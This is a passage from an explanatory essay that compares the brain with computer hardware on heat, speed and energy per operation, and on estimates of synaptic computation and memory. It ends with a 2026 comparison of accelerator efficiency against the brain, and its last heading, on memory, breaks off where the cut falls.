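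Cannell objected that the synapses' energy does not fall as the brain shrinks, and that a given amount of coolant can absorb only a limited amount of heat. If the synapses' energy stays constant, the temperature difference in the critic's own formula doubles each time the size halves. The average difference between brain and blood is at most about 2.5 °C. Shrinking the brain to a tenth of its radius would therefore raise the difference to up to 25 °C, which would kill living tissue but would not damage silicon.

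Engineered machines already handle far more concentrated heat than brains do. A 2021 GPU gives off close to a million W/m², a thousand times Cannell's figure for the brain, and heatsinks and fans are enough to cool it. Cannell accepts that the brain is nowhere near the technological limits of cooling, but notes that pumping coolant also takes energy, and a brain has little to spare. Cooling may therefore help explain the size of the brain, but it explains much less about the size of computers, which run on mains electricity.

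Heat still limits how densely engineers can pack a computer. Cannell argues that fast chips stay flat because of heat, since a thin sheet has a lot of surface for its volume. This shape also limits the number of wires that can connect a chip to outside memory. If every feature on a chip shrinks tenfold, the chip holds 100 times as many transistors, but at most ten times as many of these wires fit along its edge.

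Imec (2025), a Belgian chip research centre, simulated a way around this by stacking memory directly on top of a GPU, instead of beside it as in present designs. Stacking could fit up to four GPUs into the same area, according to Bits&Chips' *Imec halves peak temperatures in 3D HBM-on-GPU AI chips*. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM on GPU architectures* reports that, with the same cooling, the stacked GPU reached 141.7 °C at its hottest point, compared with 69.1 °C for the side-by-side design.

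In the simulation, the engineers brought the peak temperature down to 70.8 °C by merging memory stacks, cooling the package from both sides and halving the GPU's clock speed, among other changes. Halving the clock speed lowered the peak from 120 °C to below 100 °C, according to TechRadar's *HBM-on-GPU set to power the next revolution in AI accelerators*. It also reduced performance by 28%, but Bits&Chips reports that the stacked package still did more work per unit area than the side-by-side one.

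### Why neurons are slow

Chips have clock rates about a million times the top firing rate of neurons, which is about 1,000 impulses a second. Their signals are faster by a similar factor, travelling at roughly half the speed of light, compared with up to 100 metres a second for nerve impulses. The fastest signals in either machine therefore cover about 10 centimetres in the time taken by one impulse or clock cycle.

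The brain's low voltage doesn't explain its slowness. By a standard formula for silicon, *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a digital circuit at the brain's 70 millivolts could still run at millions of steps a second. Cannell's explanation is energy. If each step uses a fixed amount, power rises in proportion to speed:

| Steps per second | Power of a brain-like machine | Heat over 0.01 m² |
|---|---|---|
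| 1,000 | 10 watts | 1,000 W/m² |
| 1 million | 10 kilowatts | 1 million W/m² |
| 1 billion | 10 megawatts | 1 billion W/m² |

Ordinary cooling can already handle the middle row, since GPUs work at about that power density. For the last row Cannell gives temperatures well above that of the sun's surface, but these again come from the black-body formula. A commenter calculated that water flowing at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could remove 400 megawatts while warming from 0 to 100 °C. Those pipes would leave hardly any room for the computer, and getting the water up to speed would take 5 megawatts. Removing 10 megawatts would take only a fortieth of the flow, about 24 litres a second. That would be very hard to engineer, but the heat capacity of water doesn't rule it out.

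The figures of 10 kilowatts and 10 megawatts assume that energy per step stays the same at higher speeds. Conventional chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster, so each step uses more energy. If the 10-watt machine is already close to its minimum energy per step, the figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

### A large memory or a fast one

A machine with a fixed power supply can read only so many stored weights each second. It can have many weights and read each one rarely, or have few and read them often:

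**number of weights × reads of each weight per second = power ÷ energy per read**

Although a neuron can fire 1,000 times a second, Cannell estimates that the average synapse performs about one operation every two seconds. The brain's 10 watts power roughly 10^14 synaptic operations a second, enough to read 10^14 weights once each. The same power would support 100 billion weights read 1,000 times a second, but only 100,000 weights read a billion times a second, which is too few for most useful skills.

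Cannell holds that the large, slow memory is fundamentally more powerful, at least for a machine that learns. He estimates that a person takes in about 10^15 bits of sensory information in a lifetime, and that 2 × 10^14 synapses at 5 bits each store the same amount, which he thinks is probably not a coincidence. The match is weak evidence, because the sensory estimate depends on how much one compresses visual input, and a learner can discard most of its experience. His better argument is that a fast machine with a very small memory can't keep what it has learned, so it uses up its speed relearning the same things.

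Speed can sometimes replace memory, however. A commenter gave the example of calculating the sine of a number. With only two clock cycles, a machine would need a giant table of stored answers. With ten, it could reduce the number to a standard range and then use a much smaller table, and with 200 it could calculate the answer with no table at all. Evolution could not have found methods that need thousands of quick steps in a row, because neurons are too slow to run them. The same commenter suggested that an AI might combine a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial one, but said it was hard to know how much this would help. The trade-off allows such a machine, because a small memory takes little energy to read quickly.

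### Whether anything could think faster than an artificial brain

From all this Cannell concludes that even a superintelligence on conventional hardware could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. The time a machine takes to think is simple to write down:

**thinking time = number of steps × time per step**

Cannell's comparison gives the brain and the machine the same time per step, so they can differ only in the number of steps. His conclusion therefore amounts to the claim that no machine could use far fewer steps than a brain. Energy limits, surface areas and coolant are irrelevant to that claim.

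He supports that claim by noting that people recognise objects and do other complex tasks in 100 milliseconds to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps of about 10 milliseconds each. Even if this is close to the minimum for recognising a face, slower kinds of thought may take more steps than they need. An hour spent on a proof contains 360,000 such steps. The argument leaves out learned methods of reasoning, so it doesn't rule out a better method that reaches the proof in a tenth as many. Cannell concedes that the brain is inefficient at multiplying two large numbers, which takes people minutes and a processor almost no time.

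The conclusion also doesn't establish how a machine would compare with a person. An artificial brain running at a million steps a second would think a thousand times as fast as a human, completing a year of human thought in under nine hours. Cannell agrees that digital minds could be much faster than people, and claims only that the fastest would, like the brain, have to use few steps.

Physics limits the speed of serial work. If each step depends on fetching an item from an unpredictable place in memory, a signal has to cross the machine first. Light crosses 10 centimetres in a third of a nanosecond, so a machine of that size can take at most about 3 billion such steps a second, which is still 3 million times a neuron's top rate.

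Current GPUs fall far short of this on a brain-sized network, more because of their design than because of physics. Cannell estimates that a 2021 GPU could do enough arithmetic for one such network but had less than a thousandth of the memory, so the network would have to be spread across about 1,000 GPUs. They would have to read all their weights at every step, which takes about as long for one copy of the network as for a thousand. The GPUs would therefore run 1,000 copies at roughly human speed, and a million GPUs would run a million copies. Cannell describes this as "faster clock speed but not faster thought speed". He expects chips to avoid the problem if they store each weight beside the circuit that uses it.

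### What speed is worth

If each step uses the same energy at any speed, a fast machine uses as much electricity as a slow one for a given amount of thought, but uses it sooner. A machine drawing ten watts uses 88 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $4.40 at the 5 cents per kilowatt-hour implied by one of Cannell's examples. A machine a thousand times as fast would use $4,400 of electricity a year, but it would do a thousand years of thinking in that time, still at $4.40 for each year of thinking. An animal couldn't eat enough to power a brain running a thousand times as fast.

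Speed also spreads the purchase price over more work. A million-dollar machine that lasts three years costs $333,000 per year of thought if it runs at human speed, and $333 if it runs a thousand times as fast. This saving can justify much higher energy use. One commenter asked who would care if an AI used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as the mathematician John von Neumann, as long as it was smarter and thought a thousand times as fast. Such a machine would draw 100 megawatts, and Cannell put the electricity at $5,000 an hour. That is $44 million a year, or $44,000 per year of thought, excluding hardware.

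A buyer could instead use the same power to run a thousand copies at human speed. For work that divides easily, such as answering letters, the copies would finish as soon as a single fast machine, and Cannell thinks the same is nearly true of training. They would be no substitute on a problem where each idea depends on the one before. The fast machine could finish a year's work on such a problem overnight, unless it had to wait for a laboratory experiment.

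## Measurements of the brain: power used and operations performed

The calculations about heat and speed started from Cannell's figures of 10 watts for the brain's power use and about 10^14 synaptic operations a second. Researchers can measure the power fairly directly, but they have to infer the number of operations by multiplying the number of synapses by an average firing rate and an assumed amount of computation per impulse.

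### How much power the brain uses

Brain cells run on ATP, a molecule they make from glucose and oxygen. Measuring ATP directly in a living person is highly invasive, so researchers measure the supply of glucose and oxygen instead. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* explains that positron-emission tomography (PET) tracks how much glucose the brain consumes, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow. These methods miss the small amount of ATP that the brain can make from some amino acids.

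The usual figure for the brain's power use is 20 watts, which is 20% of the whole body's power. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, puts the body's power at about 100 watts.

The 20 watts is the energy in the glucose the brain consumes, and only part of it is used for signalling. Cells lose some as heat when they make ATP, and they use some of the ATP for upkeep. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl, Jolivet and colleagues, 2016) states that only about half of the brain's energy use is directly related to information processing. Cannell gives 10 watts without a derivation, but it is half of 20 and so a reasonable figure for signalling alone. The 20-watt figure is fairer for comparisons with chips, because a chip's rated power also includes leakage current, which does no computation.

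The brain uses only about 5% more energy during effortful, goal-directed tasks than at rest, according to a review of PET and fMRI studies by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, as reported by Quanta Magazine. *The restless brain* gives a similar figure, often less than 5%, and credits the observation to mid-20th-century work by Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues.

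The brain uses about 20 watts at rest, and reading a contract adds about 5 per cent, so an hour of reading uses about 21 watt-hours, 1 more than an hour of rest. Counting all 21 watt-hours instead of only the extra one raises the brain's energy per task about twentyfold in a comparison with computers. Olin-Ammentorp argues for counting the whole amount, because a brain can't switch off its other functions while it works.

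A resting brain goes over memories and plans, and it monitors body temperature, blood glucose, heart rate and breathing. Jordan Theriault, a neuroscientist interviewed by Quanta Magazine, thinks the brain uses most of its resting energy to predict what the body will need next. If he is right, a machine built only to read contracts could do without much of the brain's computation.

### What the energy pays for

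David Attwell and Simon Laughlin drew up the best-known energy budget in 2001, for the cortex of the rat. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* describes their method, which assigns a number of ATP molecules to each reaction, such as pumping sodium back out of a cell, and estimates how many of these reactions take place when a neuron fires. Assuming that neurons fire an average of four times a second, Attwell and Laughlin attributed 47% of the energy to the impulses and 34% to the currents they cause in receiving cells. According to *Synapses*, another 13% was used to hold cells at their resting voltage, and 6% to recycle transmitter chemicals and move calcium.

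Later work found that currents in receiving cells use more energy than impulses, reversing the earlier ranking. Attwell and Laughlin had based their estimate of the energy used by an impulse on the squid giant axon, where sodium and potassium channels are open together for longer than in mammals, so more sodium leaks in and the cell has to pump it out. Measurements in *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* put sodium entry in mammals at only 25% above the theoretical minimum. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, the early energy budgets also seem to have assumed that synapses release transmitter less often than they do. A revised budget by Harris and colleagues, reported in *The Energy Homeostasis Principle*, gives about 50% to currents in receiving cells, 22% to impulses and 20% to resting voltages.

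The share left for upkeep is also uncertain. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* estimates that signalling uses nearly 75% of the energy in grey matter, while Engl and colleagues estimate about half. To see what the upkeep consists of, Engl and colleagues blocked one process at a time in slices of juvenile rat brain and measured the change in oxygen use. Rebuilding two parts of the cells' internal skeleton took 25% and 22% of the oxygen, and making fats took 18%. A young, growing brain probably uses more energy for construction than an adult one. Laughlin told Richardson (2019) that exact percentages are hard to establish and differ between brain areas.

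In his 2003 energy budget for the human cortex, Peter Lennie calculated the firing rate that the energy supply could support, rather than assuming one. After subtracting the energy used for upkeep and for maintaining resting voltages, he had about 3.9 × 10^20 ATP molecules a minute left for impulses. Each impulse uses about 2.2 billion molecules, and the cortex has about 19 billion neurons, so the average neuron can fire 0.16 times a second.

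Carlsmith reports that Lennie estimated an average of only 0.94 impulses a second per neuron, even with assumptions that all tend to understate the energy an impulse uses. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 would use more than the whole body. Halving the energy per impulse would double these rates. The later corrections have opposing effects on the limits because they lower the estimated energy use of impulses but raise that of synapses.

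Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separate the energy used for computation (combining a neuron's incoming signals) from the energy used for communication (sending impulses to other cells). A preprint of the paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation at 0.1 watts of ATP and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. These figures support Cannell's view that wiring dominates the energy use of a large computer. The computation figure is also hard to reconcile with his higher estimates of the energy that synaptic multiplication must use, which run up to 1 watt for the whole brain.

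Levy and Calvert also find that a neuron's computation falls short of the best possible number of bits per joule by a factor of 10^8. That is 200 times Yudkowsky's figure of half a million, but Levy and Calvert count only the bits a neuron sends out. A neuron needs 2,000 to 2,500 synaptic transmissions to fire once, so counting the events at its inputs instead would reduce the gap by two or three orders of magnitude.

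### Counting synapses and impulses

No instrument counts a brain's operations. Nearly every estimate comes from the same multiplication:

**operations per second = number of synapses × average impulses per second × operations per impulse**

Anatomists have counted neurons fairly well, and one widely cited count gives 86 billion, plus or minus 8 billion. Synapses are harder to count because they are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so only an electron microscope can show them, and they start to decay soon after death. Carlsmith found that most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in all. AI Impacts uses a narrower range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14.

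The average firing rate is less certain than the number of synapses. Recordings from living animals mostly show between 0.01 and 10 impulses a second. They probably overstate the average, because active neurons are easier to detect with an electrode. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. He settles on 0.1 to 1 impulse a second, giving most weight to the energy calculations. AI Impacts uses 0.1 to 2, Cannell about 0.5 and Olin-Ammentorp 0.7.

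Quanta Magazine gives a higher average of 4 impulses a second, which a human cortex could not sustain on Lennie's energy budget. Rats can sustain it more easily because their neurons are smaller and use less energy per impulse. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites averages of 1.5 to 4 impulses a second in rodents, with individual neurons ranging from 0.15 to 16.

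All of these rates are far below the maximum neurons can reach. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey told Quanta Magazine that a neuron would convey the most information per second at about 250 impulses a second, but the most information per ATP molecule at fewer than 10. He thinks evolution favoured information per unit of energy. This is some of the best biological evidence for Cannell's view that the brain gave up speed to save energy, though it doesn't show how close the brain came to any physical limit.

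Low firing rates also make many older estimates look too high. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated 10^17 operations a second by assuming 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses each, 100 impulses a second and 5 bits per impulse. At 0.7 impulses a second, the same calculation gives about 2 × 10^15.

The last factor, the number of operations per impulse, is by far the least certain:

| Quantity | Range of estimates | Highest divided by lowest |
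|---|---|---|
| Power | 10 to 20 watts | 2 |
| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10 |
| Average impulses per second | 0.1 to 4 | 40 |
| Operations per impulse | 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 |

### Operations per joule

Olin-Ammentorp counts each impulse at a synapse as one operation. With 10^14 synapses and 0.7 impulses a second per synapse, the brain performs 7 × 10^13 operations a second. At 20 watts, that is 3.5 trillion operations per joule, or about 290 femtojoules per operation. With 10^15 synapses, it is 35 trillion per joule, or about 29 femtojoules per operation. Cannell's minimum is about 1 femtojoule, but that covers only the multiplication, while the brain's figures include the energy it uses for everything else, from wiring to upkeep.

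The range of 3.5 to 35 trillion reflects only the uncertainty about the number of synapses. Using Carlsmith's firing rates would widen it to between 0.5 and 50 trillion. Assuming the brain uses 10 watts instead of 20 would double every figure, as would counting each synaptic operation as two.

Unreliable synapses could lower the figures. According to Quanta Magazine, an impulse that reaches a synapse causes it to release its transmitter only about 20% of the time. Counting only the impulses that get through would reduce the estimate of 3.5–35 trillion to 0.7–7 trillion. The failed impulses should be left out if they are random noise that the brain tolerates to save energy, but counted if they are part of the calculation, as the random omission of signals is in some methods of training artificial networks.

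In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated the brain's operations per second from the energy used by nerve impulses, without counting synapses and impulses separately. Many long axons have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, called nodes of Ranvier, and an impulse jumps from one gap to the next. As *Brain Efficiency* explains, Merkle estimated that each jump uses about 5 × 10^−15 joules. He took the average connection to be a millimetre long, so each jump corresponds to one synaptic operation. Ten watts would then power 2 × 10^15 operations a second.

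This calculation assumes that all 10 watts go to impulses travelling along axons. If impulses take 22% to 47% of the energy, as in the two budgets for the rat, the result is 4 × 10^14 to 9 × 10^14 instead. That is close to the upper end of Olin-Ammentorp's range of 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14. Merkle's estimates depend heavily on the method. He also got 10^16 by assuming 10^15 synapses and ten impulses a second, and 10^12 to 10^14 by scaling up from the retina.

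AI Impacts estimated the brain's performance in communication instead of arithmetic. Its unit, traversed edges per second, comes from a supercomputer test in which the machine searches a large random network of points joined by lines, or edges. Each time the machine follows an edge, it must fetch information from elsewhere in memory. In the brain, the points are neurons and the edges are synapses, so an impulse crossing a synapse traverses one edge. Multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 impulses a second gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second. The supercomputer Sequoia held the computer record in November 2014, at 0.23 × 10^14.

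AI Impacts treats its figure as the minimum communication a computer would need to simulate a brain at the level of connections and firing. It leaves out signals within a neuron and assumes that the shape of the network makes little difference. The test networks have about 32 edges per node, while a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 synapses, counting both incoming and outgoing ones.

This estimate is close to the others because it also multiplies the number of synapses by their firing rate, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. AI Impacts converted it to roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second using the ratio of communication to calculation in a few existing computers. The conversion is right only if the brain has the same ratio.

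### What one impulse accomplishes

The lowest estimate is one operation per impulse. An impulse either arrives or doesn't, so a model of the receiving neuron only has to add the synaptic weight to the neuron's voltage, without multiplying. Artificial networks need a multiply-accumulate, which is two operations, because each signal is a number that many neuroscientists compare to a firing rate. A real neuron needs several impulses to express a rate, so even under this comparison each impulse accounts for fewer than two operations.

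Cannell allows up to ten operations because the timing of impulses can also carry information. For example, in some synapses, two impulses in quick succession have three times the effect of one, and three have nine times the effect. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that a synapse performs at least 40 FLOP per impulse, because its effect on the next cell rises and falls over about 20 milliseconds and must combine correctly with other signals arriving in that time. Carlsmith uses 100 as a high estimate, though two of the experts he consulted thought a model could easily summarise this rise and fall or leave it out.

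Dendrites could raise the count much further. A simple model neuron adds up its inputs in one place, but a real dendrite has many branches. Signals that arrive close together on one branch can have a larger effect than the same signals spread out, so each branch can act as a small calculating unit. The inventor Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per impulse for such effects, which brought his estimate for the whole brain to 10^19 calculations a second.

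In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network with seven layers of 128 channels each to imitate a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. The network predicted the model's impulses to the millisecond. Carlsmith reports that networks of this kind need 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP per second for each neuron they imitate. Imitating all 10^11 neurons this way would take 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP per second.

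This experiment shows that a simple weighted sum misses much of what the model neuron does, but it doesn't show that the brain needs all of that behavior. The inputs were random, and the target was a model rather than a living cell. A large network can also be an inefficient way to imitate a small device. In a 2018 study of a different type of cortical neuron, Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of a detailed model with over 90% accuracy by summing its inputs and applying a single nonlinear function.

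Levy and Calvert's energy budget gives a reason to expect dendrites to do more than add up their inputs. If a neuron uses far more energy to send an impulse to other cells than to combine signals internally, it should do as much computation as it can before it fires. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes giving artificial neurons active dendrites for the same reason.

Simulating when a neuron fires might take as much arithmetic as simulating its synapses. At one operation per impulse, Carlsmith's figures imply 100 to 10,000 synaptic operations per second for each neuron. One of the simplest standard models of firing, which adds up current until the voltage reaches a threshold, needs 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP per second because it updates the voltage every millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of different ions through the membrane, needs about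 a million FLOP per second.

Neuroscientists can't yet settle which details matter, because they don't know what tasks most circuits perform. The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a map of their connections has existed since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

### Carlsmith's range and Cannell's objection

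Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain. The mechanistic method models the brain's signalling in as much detail as the brain's tasks seem to require. Between 10^13 and 10^15 impulses reach synapses each second, so at 1 to 100 FLOP per impulse, modelling them would take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks the same range may also cover learning and the processes that determine when neurons fire.

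The functional method starts from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10^9 calculations a second and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives the method less weight because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, and machine imitations may miss some of what the retina does.

The limit method divides the brain's power by the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. At body temperature the limit is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP a second. AI Impacts used the communication method, which Carlsmith describes only briefly, without checking its estimates.

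Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured lower figures than their field as a whole.

Cannell finds the central figure reasonable but the range far too wide, because he thinks it includes "too many poorly informed estimates". His own range is 10^14 to 10^15. *Brain Efficiency* adds that Carlsmith ignored the energy used by wiring and misunderstood the practical limits of analog computing, which Cannell thinks rule out much higher figures.

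This objection is strong for operations that the brain itself performs. At 10^21 operations a second, 20 watts would leave 0.12 eV for each, about a tenth of what Cannell allows for one reliable switch. But Carlsmith was estimating what a digital computer would need, and a computer may take thousands of operations to imitate one physical event that uses little energy, as Beniaguev's network does. The brain's energy supply therefore doesn't limit how many operations a computer needs to imitate it.

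### How much the brain stores

A synapse stores information in its strength, which is closely related to its size. In 2015 Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and concluded that each stores at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies this by the number of synapses:

**10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 4.7 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 59 to 590 terabytes**

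The number of strengths depends on how clearly neighbouring strengths must differ. Bartol and colleagues required a signal as large as the noise. At that level, even an ideal observer correctly judges whether a signal is above or below a threshold only 69% of the time. Other estimates collected by Carlsmith range from 0.25 to 5 bits per synapse, and some experiments suggest that certain synapses have only two distinguishable strengths. At 0.25 bits per synapse, the total would be 3 to 31 terabytes. The calculation also applies a measurement from one region to the whole brain.

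A computer might need much more memory than this to store the same network, because the 4.7 bits record only a connection's strength. In a brain, the position of a synapse determines which neurons it connects. A computer that listed each connection separately would need another 37 bits per connection to identify one neuron among 86 billion, making the total almost nine times as large. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of the brain, storing all the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more than he had, so his program regenerated the anatomy at every time step.

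## Surveys of chips: operations per joule and memory compared with the brain

Chip makers publish how fast their products calculate and how much power they draw. Dividing speed by power gives a chip's operations per joule. Olin-Ammentorp used speeds and power ratings from the Lincoln AI Computing Survey to compare 170 AI accelerators, which are chips and systems built for neural-network arithmetic, with the brain's estimated 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule.

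Most of the 170 accelerators fell below 3.5 trillion. Those near or above that figure tended to use short numbers, such as 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers. Short numbers need smaller circuits and less energy, but they reduce accuracy somewhat. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) describes how designers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers for training AI models, and more recently to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers for running them, where small errors matter less.

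Olin-Ammentorp also extrapolated the trend in energy per digital multiplication. If it continues, a multiplication could use no more energy than a synaptic operation within the next decade.

The comparison favours chips in two ways. Chip makers usually count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, while Olin-Ammentorp counts an impulse at a synapse as one. Counting the impulse as two as well raises the brain's range to 7 to 70 trillion operations per joule. The extrapolation also includes only the energy for the multiplication, while the brain's figure includes all the energy the brain uses.

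### The leading accelerators of 2026

Nvidia rates Rubin, its newest GPU for data centres, at 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. AMD rates its MI455X at up to 40,000 trillion. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts Rubin's power use at 1,800 to 2,300 watts. AlgeriaTech reports more than 2,000 watts for the MI455X and almost 245,000 watts for a full rack. AMD's previous flagship, the MI355X of 2025, draws 1,400 watts, nearly double the power of its 2023 predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Instinct MI355X accelerator will reportedly consume 1,400 watts*.

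Dividing speed by power gives these peak figures, in trillions of operations per joule:

| Hardware | Power | 4-bit | 8-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 1,400 watts | 7.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| AMD MI455X | over 2,000 watts | under 20 | under 10 | – |
| Rack of MI455X chips | 245 kilowatts | 12 | 5.7 | – |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,800–2,300 watts | 22–28 | 7.6–9.7 | 1.7–2.2 |
| Site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs | 100 megawatts | 20 | 7 | 1.6 |
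| Brain, two operations per impulse | 20 watts | 7–70 at any precision | | |

At their peak speeds, the newest chips are therefore within the brain's range, but only at low precision. Rubin is well within it at 4 bits and barely within it at 8. At 16 bits it is below the range and hardly more efficient than the MI355X. Four bits is a reasonable precision for running a trained network, since the best-known measurement of synapses found 4.7 bits per synapse. Training usually needs higher precision, while the brain learns with the same synapses it uses for everything else.

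The makers' 4-bit speeds can also include multiplications that the chip skips. *AMD Instinct MI355X Full Specs* lists two speeds for that chip, about 10,000 trillion operations a second and about 20,000 trillion for "sparse" networks. Many weights in a sparse network are zero, so the chip can skip up to half of the multiplications, but the higher figure includes them. The table uses the lower figure because the brain estimate counts only impulses that arrive. Sharma describes Rubin's 50,000 trillion as a sparse figure. Nvidia gives 35,000 trillion for 4-bit training on Rubin, or 15 to 19 trillion per joule, which is still within the brain's range.

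The same ambiguity makes it hard to judge progress between generations. Sharma gives a figure of 40 trillion 4-bit operations per joule for the B200, a GPU from Nvidia's previous Blackwell generation, which would make Rubin less efficient than the chip it replaces. But Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin is five times as fast as Blackwell on 4-bit work, which implies 10,000 trillion operations per second for Blackwell. At Sharma's figure of about 1,000 watts, that is 10 trillion operations per joule, less than half of Rubin's efficiency.

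### From peak speed to speed in use

Memory usually can't deliver numbers fast enough for a chip to reach its peak speed. Rubin reads 22 terabytes a second from its main memory, which is 44 trillion 4-bit weights at half a byte each. Its arithmetic circuits could perform 25,000 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, so the chip has to use each weight about 570 times per read to keep them all busy.

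The table below shows how one Rubin GPU's performance falls from its peak to what it achieves in practice. The last two rows are illustrative assumptions, because the losses vary with the workload.

| What the calculation includes | Trillions of 4-bit operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Peak speed at 2,300 watts | 22 |
| Cooling and power conversion, adding 30% to the power | 17 |
| No work to do half the time | 8 |
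| Each weight used 57 times per reading, not 570 | 0.8 |

The 30% for cooling and power conversion is within the 20% to 50% range that Sharma gives as typical. The last two rows are somewhat pessimistic, because a waiting chip draws less than its full power. The table leaves out further losses in large systems. Liang points out that chips spread over many racks use substantial energy to exchange data and sit idle while waiting for each other's results.

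The final figure is close to the 1 trillion that Sharma assumes for AI hardware in use in 2026, but neither is a measurement. If hardware reached 0.8 trillion, the brain's advantage would be between 8-fold and 80-fold.

Losses like these also explain why users may see much less improvement than peak speeds suggest. The technical blogger chuanli11 (2026) guesses in *Vera Rubin NVL72* that a rack of Rubin GPUs will run most unmodified programs 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a rack from the previous generation. Nvidia claims a fivefold gain for running models that suit its 4-bit format.

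### Why published gaps range from nothing to eight orders of magnitude

Olin-Ammentorp finds that some chips have already reached the low end of the brain's range. Sharma reports that the brain is still 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude ahead, and Ma and Guo (2025) claim in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* that it is seven to eight orders of magnitude ahead. All three assume the brain uses about 20 watts, so that figure doesn't explain why their results differ.

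Most of the difference comes from how many operations each author attributes to the brain. Sharma uses 10^15 to 10^17 per second, Liang uses 10^18, and Ma and Guo use 6.24 × 10^18. The last column of the next table compares each estimate with the same chip, Rubin, at its 4-bit peak of 22 trillion operations per joule.

| Source | Brain's operations per second | Brain's operations per joule | Brain's efficiency divided by Rubin's |
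|---|---|---|---|
| Olin-Ammentorp | 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 | 3.5 to 35 trillion | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| Sharma | 10^15 to 10^17 | 50 to 5,000 trillion | 2 to 230 |
| Liang | 10^18 | 40,000 trillion | 1,800 |
| Ma and Guo | 6.24 × 10^18 | 310,000 trillion | 14,000 |

Even for the same chip, the estimates span almost five orders of magnitude, and the choice of chip adds about three more. Ma and Guo compare the brain with processors and graphics cards that perform 0.014 to 0.21 trillion operations per joule. These figures are low partly because the chips work on longer numbers. A Rubin GPU at 4 bits performs 100 to 1,600 times as many operations per joule. Even with the chips Ma and Guo use, the gap is about six orders of magnitude for the graphics cards and seven for the processors, one less than they claim.

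Choosing an old chip has a similar effect. By Liang's figures, the GPUs of 2012 were six to seven orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than the brain. Liang estimates that by 2025 GPU efficiency had improved about 100-fold at 16 bits and up to 1,000-fold with the change to 4 bits. That would leave a gap of three to five orders of magnitude, still assuming that the brain performs 10^18 operations a second.

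The two highest counts have weak support. Liang takes 10^18 from earlier work without deriving it. Ma and Guo model small groups of neurons as storing information in repeating patterns of impulses, and get 6.24 × 10^18 from the amount of memory such a brain could work through in a given time. That figure depends on a storage estimate of 7.48 × 10^18 bytes. The estimate assumes that the brain can distinguish moments separated by the Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds, although a nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond.

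Their second, more conventional method counts 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP for each impulse a neuron fires, but assumes that all 86 billion neurons fire at their maximum rate of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. This gives up to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP per second. With Olin-Ammentorp's average rate of 0.7 impulses a second, the same method gives 6 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 FLOP per second, almost exactly Olin-Ammentorp's range.

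Ma and Guo's claim that the brain reaches 79% of the Landauer limit depends on the same count of 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second. They calculate that this rate needs at least 2.37 watts, and they compare that with the roughly 3 watts the brain uses for computing and communication. At 7 × 10^14 operations a second, the minimum would be about 9,000 times lower, and the brain would reach less than 0.01% of the limit.

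Sharma's range is easier to defend because it allows for calculations inside dendrites as well as impulses at synapses. It measures something slightly different from Olin-Ammentorp's, since the higher figures are closer to what a computer might need to imitate the brain than to a count of synaptic events. Sharma calls the brain a rough yardstick and gives each comparison an uncertainty of at least a factor of ten either way. The low count is the natural one for comparing a synapse with a multiplier, and chips at their peak have caught up with the brain by that count.

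### Memory is further behind than arithmetic

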